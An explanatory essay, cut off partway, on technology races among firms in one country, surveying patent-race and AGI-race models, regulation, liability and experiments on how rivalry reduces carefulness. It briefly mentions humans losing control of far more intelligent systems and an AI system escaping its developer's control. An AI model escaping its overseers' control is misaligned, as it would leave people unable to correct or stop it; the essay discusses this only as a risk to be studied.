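# Technology races within one country: how fast they ran and what they did to safety

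## What a domestic technology race is, and how to measure its speed and safety

A technology race is a contest to be first with a new product or capability, among people who expect to benefit from being first. Governments have raced to build atomic bombs and to land on the Moon. Companies, often from the same country, have raced to sell the first drug of its kind, deliver a new airliner or run a car without a driver. The American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) race against each other, while politicians in Washington describe them as representing the country in a contest with China. Older races offer evidence on whether American AI companies would still race if they had no foreign rival, and whether they would take fewer risks.

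Commentators disagree about how much the rivalry with China drives AI companies to race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, expect that "normal competitive pressures" would remain without the idea of a race against China, but that companies would balance safety against gain more carefully, if only to avoid liability. The historian Niall Ferguson also thinks that less rivalry between the superpowers would moderate the companies' behaviour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attributes the pressure to a handful of domestic companies racing for market share and investors' cash, a motive that doesn't depend on China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, concedes part of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that the pursuit of profit can set off a race to the bottom and worsen the dangers of AI. President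 Trump opposes slowing down because the United States would risk its lead over China, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*, while Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Chinese threat as a tool that companies use against regulation. All of these people are guessing about a world without the foreign rival. Past races between firms in the same country provide actual evidence, but interpreting it requires some definitions.

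### Who races, and who can stop them

The two facts about a race that matter most for safety are where the racers come from and whether one authority can restrain them all. In a domestic race, the racers are mainly firms that one government can regulate, fine or stop. In an interstate race, they are governments or government-directed projects, and no higher authority can restrain them. In a mixed race, firms from different countries compete, or firms compete while governments pay or pressure them.

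To see why authority matters, suppose four companies would each gladly spend another six months on testing if the other three did the same, but none will do it alone. A government with power over all four can order the six months, and none of them loses its place. Two rival governments in the same position can only exchange promises, and each must then check that the other keeps them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the same point about AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard outside the bounds of the sovereign state.

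Amodei's plan for slowing AI makes the same distinction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes one step in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate step.

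A government may also have the power to restrain every competitor without using it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists examples of how other American industries have been supervised: safety certificates that building codes and insurers made all but compulsory from the 1890s, oversight of stockbrokers after the crash of 1929, federal enforcement in aviation, and the institute that every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. He finds nothing comparable for AI, and he doubts that a regulator could restrain the leading companies any better than the FBI restrained the Mafia in the 1950s and 1960s.

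That last claim goes further than his evidence. By his own account, Washington made a conscious decision not to regulate AI, and a later government could reverse that decision more easily than it could overcome an inability to regulate. The contest among American AI companies therefore counts as domestic, since the authority to regulate it exists. Whether that authority has any effect is a separate question. Ferguson borrows from Andy Hall a useful list of what an effective arrangement needs: independent assessment by experts, consequences for staying out, participation wide enough to prevent free-riding, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. Amodei (2026) raises the same issue in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation, when he asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong. Where nobody requires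 developers to hold back, a domestic race may run much like one between states.

### Races and ordinary competition

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* describes a technology race as a situation in which firms, laboratories or states may benefit from being first to develop, deploy or control a technology, and the same incentive can push them to accept more risk. Most business rivalry is not a race in this sense. Two airlines that cut fares on the same route compete, but neither gains much by cutting them a week earlier.

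By that standard, there have been fewer races than people suppose. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives electricity, the car and the computer as examples. Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich, but all developed countries soon had the technology, and the balance of power among them hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because they were "binary": a country either had them or did not. By contrast, when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI is more like the bombers, unless there is a "hard takeoff", in which a system passes some threshold and then improves itself so fast that whoever arrives second has nothing comparable.

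Arbel and Tokson agree that AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. But a lead can still be valuable without one. They name stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest computer chips as fields where a lead has lasted for decades.

Alexander's argument has a larger gap when applied to companies, because he asks what being first did for countries. Edison's fortune did not affect the balance of power, but it mattered a great deal to Edison, and a firm decides how much to hurry based on what it stands to gain itself. Law and custom can reward being first even when the technology itself does not. A patent shuts out an inventor who arrives second with the same thing, and an airline that has bought one type of jet and trained its pilots and mechanics on it will not soon switch to another.

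One practical test for a race is how much a firm would lose by finishing six months late with an equally good product. In ordinary competition it would lose about six months of sales, but in a race it would lose most of the market. Economists who model such contests use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly a small advantage in speed or power determines who wins the prize. Because managers act on the prize they expect, even a mistaken belief that the prize is decisive can start a race.

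### Measuring speed

The simplest measure of speed is development time, which runs from commitment to a project until its first regular use. The choice of dates matters because moving either one can make a four-year project look like a six-year one. A company may work on a design for years before its board approves it, and a test flight or a drive around a closed track does not count as regular use.

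The lead is the time by which the first finisher beats the second. It measures how close a race was but has little to do with pace, since two slow projects can finish in the same week. Some leads in AI have been short. Arbel and Tokson count four months between o1, the first "reasoning" model from the American company OpenAI, in September 2024, and R1, a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They attribute the short lead to the release of o1, which showed everyone else which approach worked and where to put their effort, rather than to the two companies being equally fast.

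Rivalry's effect on speed is the time it saved, which neither figure measures. If a similar project without a rival would have taken *T*₀ months and the raced one took *T*₁, the saving is *T*₀ − *T*₁. Nobody observes *T*₀, so historians usually estimate it from an older project, perhaps one by the same firm. But the newer project inherits tools and trained people from the older one and would probably have gone faster even without a rival. Firms also tend to start racing when a technology is ready to be developed. In that case, the short development time helped cause the race but gets counted as an effect of it.

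### Measuring safety

A safety margin is the testing, redundancy, spare strength or delay that builders add beyond what a product needs to work on a normal day. Reducing it has no visible effect on a normal day, which makes it tempting when a rival is close.

One way to detect a safety cut is to compare the test plan from the start of a project with the tests engineers ran, and count the ones they skipped. The count needs judgment, because some tests repeat others and some are the only check on a part whose failure could kill people. Another way is to look for products shipped with defects that someone in the firm had already found. The evidence for this comes from memos, court files and official inquiries, so a firm whose engineers write everything down will look worse than one whose engineers keep quiet.

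The remaining measure is harm per unit of use. In aviation, the usual figure is the hull-loss rate, which is the number of aircraft destroyed per million departures. For drugs, it can be serious reactions per thousand patients, and for cars, injuries per million miles. Without dividing by use, a popular product could look more dangerous just because it is used more.

The rate of harm is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is weak for rare disasters. If an airliner has a true hull-loss rate of one per million departures and its fleet makes 200,000 departures a year, one loss is expected in five years, but there is a 37% chance of none (e⁻¹, if accidents occur independently). A design twice as dangerous would still have about a one-in-seven chance of no losses in that time. The difficulty is greater for AI. The harm that Rendall and colleagues fear most is that people lose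 control of systems far more intelligent than themselves, and the rate of that harm would be zero until it happened.

### A fast project that is also the safer one

A race's speed is not a measure of its risk, as this invented example shows. Two shipyards, Northline and Southline, each plan an electric ferry. Without a rival, each yard would need 60 months: 18 for the design, 12 to build a test hull, 24 to run 400 tests on it one after another, and 6 for certification.

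Northline hears of its rival, borrows money and builds three test hulls at once. Running the tests side by side takes 8 months instead of 24, which saves 16 months, and Northline finishes in 44 months with all 400 tests done. Southline cannot borrow, so it drops 100 tests, which saves 6 months, and sells the ferry with a door latch that its engineers have seen jam. It finishes in 54 months, 10 months after Northline. In the first million passenger trips, 2 people are hurt on Northline's ferries and 9 on Southline's.

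Both yards had a rival and hurried. Northline saved time by spending more money, and Southline by reducing its safety margin. So a study of a real case should look for how the developers saved time. Northline's method also carried a risk. If a test had exposed a bad hull, the yard would have had to rebuild three, which would have given it a strong reason to call the result acceptable.

### Sorting the cases

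| Contest | Main racers | Who could restrain them all | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-body airliners, around 1970 | McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed | US government | Domestic |
| Search engines | Google, Yahoo, Microsoft | US government | Domestic |
| Self-driving cars in the US | Waymo, Cruise, Tesla | US state and federal governments | Domestic |
| New drugs | American, European and Japanese firms | Each country's regulator, within its own market | Mixed, close to domestic |
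| Smartphones | Apple, Samsung | No single government | Mixed |
| Atomic bomb; Moon landing | National projects | Nobody | Interstate |
| Frontier AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Chinese developers | US government, for the American firms only | Domestic at home, mixed abroad |

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

Few of these races are purely domestic. Lockheed's wide-body jet used engines from Rolls-Royce, and when Rolls-Royce collapsed in 1971, an American race came to depend on the British government's decision to step in. For drug companies, the two tests give different results. Their laboratories and shareholders are spread over several countries, so the race is mixed by nationality. But a Swiss firm that wants to sell a pill in the United States needs the same American approval as a firm from New Jersey. This shared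 requirement probably matters more for safety than nationality does, which is why drug races are close to the domestic cases.

### The trouble with case histories

Technology races that led to disasters are better documented than uneventful ones, which leave mostly press releases. After an accident, an official inquiry, lawsuits and press coverage produce the documents a historian needs. For example, books have been written about the 1974 crash of a DC-10, McDonnell Douglas's entry in the wide-body race, which lost a cargo door near Paris, killing everyone on board.

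The distortion can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 races end in disaster, and historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. A reader who finds all 17 accounts will see disasters in nearly half of them, although only one race in ten ended that way.

Even a full list of races would not show whether rivals made projects more dangerous. That requires a comparison with similar projects that had no rival, and these are rare. Investigators who look for schedule pressure will also nearly always find it, because projects without competitors have deadlines and budgets too. A memo in which a manager waives a test and names the rival as the reason is much better evidence than an accident that happened during a race.

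Age also complicates the comparison, because young technologies fail more often no matter who builds them, and races tend to involve young technologies. A fair comparison uses raced and unraced products of the same age, say in their first five years of service, with similar amounts of use.

Comparing firms with states introduces a further bias in the opposite direction. Courts can demand files from a company in a domestic race. Governments in an interstate race can classify theirs, and have sometimes hidden fatal accidents for decades. A count of published accidents would therefore make races between states look safer than they were.

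## What formal models predict when a rival is removed

Theorists use formal models to study how a race would change if one racer were removed, since real races can't be rerun. They specify what each racer wants and what it can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer would gain by changing its own choice alone. They then remove a rival and solve the model again. In most of these models, the race slows down when a racer leaves. Results conflict on whether it also becomes safer, because the models differ in a few assumptions that anyone can compare with a real industry.

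### Patent races

The oldest of these models are about patents and leave safety out. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical firms competing for a single prize that goes entirely to the first to finish. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start. A larger payment raises the firm's chance of finishing in any given year (its yearly rate), with diminishing returns beyond some point, but the finishing date is still random. A firm's chance of winning is its own yearly rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. The average wait for the first invention, in years, is one divided by that sum.

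In Loury's model, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because the same money buys a smaller chance of the prize. The first invention still comes sooner, because the extra firms' investment more than offsets these cuts. This result requires that when one firm spends more, the others reduce their spending only slightly.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the model so that firms spend at a steady rate until one of them wins. With that change, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. This is because a rival may win soon, which would also end the firm's spending, so running fast costs less than it would if the firm had to pay everything in advance.

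In a hypothetical example, three firms each have a yearly rate of 0.2, so their rates sum to 0.6 and the first invention takes 20 months on average. If one firm is removed, the other two might raise their rates to 0.24 under Loury's assumptions, making the average wait 25 months. Under Lee and Wilde's, they might lower their rates to 0.17, making it 35 months. The race slows in both cases, but engineers at the remaining firms would have bigger budgets under Loury's assumptions and smaller ones under Lee and Wilde's.

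A slower race can be an improvement even when the technology is harmless. Loury showed that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because part of what it gains by winning is a rival's loss. He also showed that free entry brings in too many firms.

In these models, a racer can go faster only by spending more money, as the shipyard Northline did when it built three test hulls at once. To describe a yard like Southline, which skipped tests, a model must let a racer go faster by accepting more risk. In Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's model, scientists choose between publishing early and doing the work well. For AI, the best-known model of this kind is in a short paper from Oxford.

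### Adding a choice about safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. It then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

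A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, skimping on safety gains a team very little. When μ is close to zero, skimping decides the race, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

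Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing another team win. The cost is a higher risk of disaster, but the team bears this extra risk only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is

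1 − μ/(*en*)

as long as μ is less than *en*. Above that, the risk is zero.

Both more teams and more enmity raise the risk. With μ = 1 and six teams at full enmity, the formula gives a risk of 83%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 67%, and then removing one of the six teams lowers it to 60%. Most of the improvement comes from the lower enmity, which suggests that the hostility a foreign rival brings matters more than the addition of another team. The model cannot represent the American case exactly, because every team in it feels the same enmity towards every other, whereas an American company might mind losing to a Chinese company far more than losing to another American one.

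In this model, information about capabilities raises the risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A team that knows it is barely ahead therefore takes hardly any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

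In one version of the model, extra teams reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Extra teams help only when skill matters a great deal. At μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

The result about information depends on the extreme assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck, so that a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win. In its two-player version, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races it is often safer, because racers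 who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. For most values of the model's other quantities, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones.

### When more firms mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again assumes limited budgets, as the patent-race models did. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

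When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago, told its Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that the race becomes riskier with every firm trying to outpace the others.

There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, and that a catastrophe has a 15% chance of happening and would cost everyone 100. Even a firm certain of winning would expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four others will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −15. If its entry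 doesn't change the risk, the firm does better by joining as one of five equal racers, because it then expects a fifth of the 8.5 prize, or 1.7, for a total of −13.3.

This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone spares each firm from having to keep pace.

The effect of removing a foreign rival depends on what happens to its money. If the rival's resources disappear with it, the race has fewer firms and less total speed, and both changes point towards a slower, safer race. If investors move the money to the American firms, each firm has more resources, which always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources may also reduce the risk of catastrophe, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, because a better-funded firm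 can afford both speed and safety. Above that number, they increase the risk. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether five American companies would be above or below it, such as how much danger an extra billion dollars of safety work removes.

### When the keenest player sets the risk

Polborn (2025) had reached a different answer on his own a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, each of *N* players chooses a level *x* for its version of a technology, where a higher *x* means weaker restrictions and a stronger product. If any player's *x* crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, all the players suffer a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the player with the highest *x*.

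If there is no catastrophe, the players compete with the products they have. A player's probability of winning is its own *x* raised to the power α, divided by the sum of every player's *x* raised to the same power. α is the decisiveness of the race. At α = 2, a player twice as loose as its only opponent wins 80% of the time.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between losing and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss.

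Players can value the prize differently, yet in equilibrium they all choose the same *x*. A player who is more careful than the loosest one gives up strength without making anybody safer, so it has every reason to catch up. Only a player at the front has a reason to stop, because only its next step adds to the danger. The keenest player, with the highest π, is the last to want to stop, and the others follow it all the way. For a level *x* short of the maximum to be an equilibrium, the following condition must hold:

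(*N* − 1)/*N*² × απ/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ ε(*x*)

On the left, *N* is the number of players, α is decisiveness, and π is the highest value any player puts on winning. Together they measure the temptation to loosen a little more. On the right, ε(*x*) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when *x* rises by 1%. If a 1% loosening cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, the elasticity is 2.

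In this example, α = 2 and five American firms each value winning at π = 0.5. Their foreign rival values winning either much more, at π = 2, or the same, at π = 0.5.

| Players | Highest π | Temptation (left side) | Chance of catastrophe if risk rises in a straight line with *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms and a keener foreign rival | 2 | 0.417 | 29% |
| Five firms and an equally keen foreign rival | 0.5 | 0.128 | 11% |
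| Five firms alone | 0.5 | 0.145 | 13% |

The last column uses Polborn's simplest example, in which the chance of catastrophe, *p*, rises by the same amount with each step of loosening. The elasticity is then *p*/(1 − *p*), which starts at zero and rises as restraint loosens. The players keep loosening until the elasticity equals the temptation. With a larger figure on the left, they stop at looser restraint and a higher *p*. The condition excludes only small departures from the equilibrium, but checking for large ones does not change the percentages in the table.

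Removing the much keener rival cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half. Removing the equally keen one raises it slightly, because in a smaller field each small advantage is more likely to decide the winner. With these numbers, removing a foreign rival helps if its π is above about 0.57, which is only a little keener than the American firms. π = 2 is extreme, since a player with that value would accept a two-in-three chance of catastrophe for a one-in-three chance of winning. At π = 1, removing the rival lowers the chance of catastrophe from 19% to 13%.

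Two is the worst number of players as long as the keenest player has a π of 1 or less. At π = 2, three players are slightly worse than two. A single developer has no temptation, since *N* − 1 is zero, but removing a Chinese rival would not bring America close to having a single developer while several American companies were still racing.

Decisiveness (α) can matter more than the number of players or how much they want to win. If two players value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 7% at α = 3 to about 42% at α = 30. If α is high enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restraint.

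Even when a safer equilibrium exists, it is also an equilibrium for every firm to drop all restraint, because a firm that holds back when no others do loses strength and prevents nothing. Polborn points to an argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and he notes that they do so if they move one after another. But the firms would need to believe that their rivals will hold back, and a foreign government they distrust could destroy that belief even if it is no keener to win than they are.

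### Why the results differ

These models differ on how the number of racers affects safety mainly because they assume different consequences for a careless racer. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, skimping on safety hurts a team only if it would have won anyway. The chance of that falls as more teams join, but the gain from skimping does not fall with it, so teams in a larger field take more risks. The 2026 model also depends on which firm reaches AGI first, and adding firms shifts resources towards speed.

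In Polborn's model, any player can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it would have won. A player at the front therefore faces nearly the full expected harm from loosening its safety precautions further, however many rivals it has. The benefit of loosening them shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a small advantage over one of many rivals rarely determines who wins.

Polborn's assumption seems closer to the AI industry, where several companies release systems of similar strength within months of each other, and the runner-up's system could do as much harm as the leader's. But losers can add to the danger in other ways. Emery and colleagues let the overall risk depend on a weighted sum of both players' precautions, and found that the race became more dangerous as the loser's precautions were given more weight. In that setting, a player can rely on the other's precautions, as countries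 rely on each other to cut carbon emissions. The loser is also likely to be the weaker player, which takes fewer precautions.

Polborn's model also differs from an AI race in how it treats time. Its players never get tired, run out of money or arrive early, so it can't show whether removing a rival would slow AI down. The patent-race models and the 2026 paper are relevant to that question, and they suggest the race would slow unless the departing rival's money goes to those who remain.

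All of these models of dangerous races also assume that a disaster harms every racer, which was not true in many older industries. If one manufacturer's airliner crashes, its rival may even gain orders. A firm in that position is harmed more by its own carelessness than its competitors are, although its passengers suffer most of the harm.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can have no deterrent effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models the timing of the race to AGI and finds that the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision because it appears in every player's payoff. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a firm faces the same danger whether it wins or loses, so making the danger ten times worse does not change its choice. Polborn's players do respond to danger, because each can still make it worse when in the lead. By Tan's reasoning,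 a penalty that fell only on the responsible firm would not cancel out, and a government can impose one.

### What one government can change

The effect of such a penalty is clearest in a model of a race between two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, has each country choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

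A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, so the gain is 24. If *c* is 15, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and ends with 45 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had kept to the baseline pace. If *c* is 40, it is stable for both to keep to the baseline pace. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates loses the 40 whether or not it accelerates too.

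If the two racers are firms under one government, the government can fine them for accelerating. With *c* at 15, a fine above 9 makes it unprofitable for a firm to accelerate while the other holds back. Between 9 and 24, the firms still need to trust each other, because a firm that expects its rival to accelerate would accept the fine and accelerate too. Above 24, holding back is best whatever the other firm does. These are expected fines, so a fine of 50 with a one-in-five chance of being caught counts as only 10, and the firms would still need to trust each other.

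A regulator could also set a legal minimum for how tightly anyone must restrain the technology. In Polborn's model, this minimum applies in the worst equilibrium as well as the best, so firms that expect the worst of each other loosen their restraints only to that minimum. Taxing the winner is another option. If a tax halved the value of winning for the five American firms, from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 13% to about 7%.

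Liability changes the payoffs less directly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that can release an AI product now or test it for another period. The paper starts with a firm that has no competitors. This firm makes the best choice for society when the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the benefits. Suppose a safe product would earn the firm 20 and benefit consumers by 60, and an unsafe one would do 400 of harm. The firm receives a quarter of the benefits, so the right liability is a quarter of the harm, or 100. Charging it the full 400 would make it too cautious.

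When a second firm enters, liability at that level is no longer enough. If the first to release a product keeps a larger share of the market, both may release too early, even though they would earn more together by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because the advantage of releasing first is worth most when both products turn out to be safe. Sometimes a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for regulating risky releases directly, in addition to liability.

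In this model, competition can also make firms wait too long. When testing is poor and the two technologies are similar, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from its accidents. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too soon when the technology is fairly likely to be safe and wait too long when it is more dangerous. At still higher risk, no firm releases early, with or without competition. The results apply to products that a firm can withdraw after trouble, and the paper gives self-driving cars as an example. A company cannot withdraw an AI system that has escaped its control, and no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

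Firms under one government could also sign an agreement and have the courts enforce it, if competition law allowed it. In the 2026 model, when one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer path, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The paper also considers mergers and a cautious public project. Emery and colleagues note that proposals to tax AI development or steer it through public purchasing assume that the technology will be developed within one state.

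Governments racing each other have to use a threat instead of a fine. In a repeated version of the RAND model, each country keeps to the baseline pace as long as the other does, and accelerates permanently once the other breaks the agreement. This works best when the race is likely to continue into another round and the baseline pace brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating. Each country must also be able to detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues put much of their hope in verification.

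*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, enmity either increases the risk or has no effect. The most dangerous laggard is a bitter enemy that is close enough to win by cutting corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. The model therefore gives little reason to expect that removing a weak or friendly foreign rival would reduce the risk much.

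Some theorists reject the assumption that racing is each state's best choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the RAND payoffs, a smaller gap between *A* and *B* can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a situation where both sides can safely hold back. The obstacle would then be mistrust, which better verification could reduce.

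In a mixed race, a government can restrain only its own firms. Suppose Washington limits Polborn's five American firms to the 13% level of risk that they would choose alone. The much keener foreign rival would then choose about 32%, up from 29% without any limit, because a little more risk gives it a large advantage over firms that cannot respond. A much stricter limit of 5% would lead the rival to reduce its risk to about 21%, because it could then win comfortably. But the American firms' combined chance of winning, if no catastrophe occurred, would fall from about 83% to about 22%. If the foreign rival disappeared, the same 5% limit would reduce the whole risk to 5%, and one of the American firms would still win.

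## Experiments and large datasets on rivalry, speed and quality

The models of dangerous races assume that people take less care when a rival is close. Experimenters can test this by giving some people a rival and letting others work alone, but only in games played for small sums, where a careless player loses money and nobody is hurt. Real projects have higher stakes, but their rivals aren't assigned at random, so it is harder to tell whether rivalry made people less careful.

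### Guessing before a rival does

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) showed 260 students at Arizona State University grids of 25 black tiles. Each tile hid yellow or blue, and the player had to guess which colour was more common in the grid. Players could click on tiles to reveal their colours, one tile per second. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

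Opening more tiles made a guess more likely to be right. For example, if a player has seen six yellow tiles and one blue, and every arrangement of the other 18 is equally likely, yellow is the right answer 88% of the time. But each click took time, and even students without a rival had a reason to stop before opening every tile, because they had 20 minutes to get through as many grids as they could.

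The other students played against the recorded guesses of an earlier player who had worked alone. A guess earned nothing if the earlier player had correctly guessed the same grid faster. Students with a rival opened 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% range: 2.4 to 5.0), and their accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. They didn't earn detectably less per minute, so hurrying made sense for each player despite the lower accuracy.

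A second version of the game let players speed up without losing accuracy. They had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so a player who calculated faster could collect the same information in less time. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder at tasks like this. Here, students with a rival solved the problems no faster than those without one, opened 3.1 fewer tiles and again lost 7 points of accuracy. Like the invented shipyard Southline, they saved time by skipping tests, although they could have worked harder instead.

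Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early may have taken less effort than calculating faster. If so, rivalry would increase effort mainly when people have no easier way to win. The arithmetic may also have been too simple for anyone to speed up much.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of racing. First, students were not assigned to compete entirely at random. A student played against a recording of an earlier player of the same sex if one was available, and otherwise played alone. It's hard to see why this would have put the more careless students in one group. The second weakness is larger. The recorded rival had played under no pressure and could not react, while in a real race each side can respond to the other's haste.

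Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player's best response depends on how careful the rival is. Against a careful rival, a player does best by opening the same number of tiles as the rival or slightly fewer. Against a rival who guesses after only a few tiles, a player does best by opening many, because the rival will often be wrong and leave the point unclaimed. A careful company that releases its product second can therefore do well in markets where customers abandon a faulty first product, but not where the first product locks them in.

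In other games, rivalry has a larger effect. *Decisions from experience competitive search and choice in kind and wicked environments* (2020) describes a game in which 277 people sampled uncertain options before choosing one. People searching alone took about 14 samples, while people with competitors took about 4 and made worse choices overall. According to the paper, though, searching so briefly may be efficient, because a competitor can take the better option first. In *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated a profession of scientists competing to publish first and found that it evolved towards smaller samples.

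### Competition and honesty

The players who guessed early broke no rule and deceived nobody. It is a separate question whether rivalry encourages worse conduct, such as selling a product with a defect that the company's engineers have already found.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each, and within each design to a competition or control group.

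In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. Those in the competition group got another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen participant. The gap between claimed and real scores measured cheating. In another design, the best of 25 people at a dull computer task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. The puzzle design is closer to a technology race because cheating helped people win, whereas giving less to charity didn't help anyone win the £10.

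Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.027 to 0.144), which is a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people in competition behaved worse than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

Results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Four designs gave strong evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and one gave strong evidence that it improved behaviour. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Any single experiment on competition, including the one with the tiles, could therefore be misleading.

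The small average effect is itself somewhat uncertain. The research teams had rated each other's designs beforehand, and the higher-rated half gave no clear evidence of harm. In four designs, unequal numbers of people dropped out of the two groups, and excluding those designs reduces the average effect to 0.066. Designs in which bad behaviour helped people win showed no clearly larger effect than the others, though Huber and colleagues had too few designs to detect a moderate difference. The participants were also strangers competing online for small sums, a very different situation from that of a manager whose company may fail if a rival launches first. Still, these results give little support to the idea that competition makes people dishonest in general.

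### A model of when to publish

The best evidence from people with careers at stake comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists get more credit for a structure if they publish it first, and Hill and Stein measured how this affects the speed and quality of their work. Economists have written many models of innovation races but measured few actual races. Hill and Stein name just three earlier empirical studies as notable exceptions.

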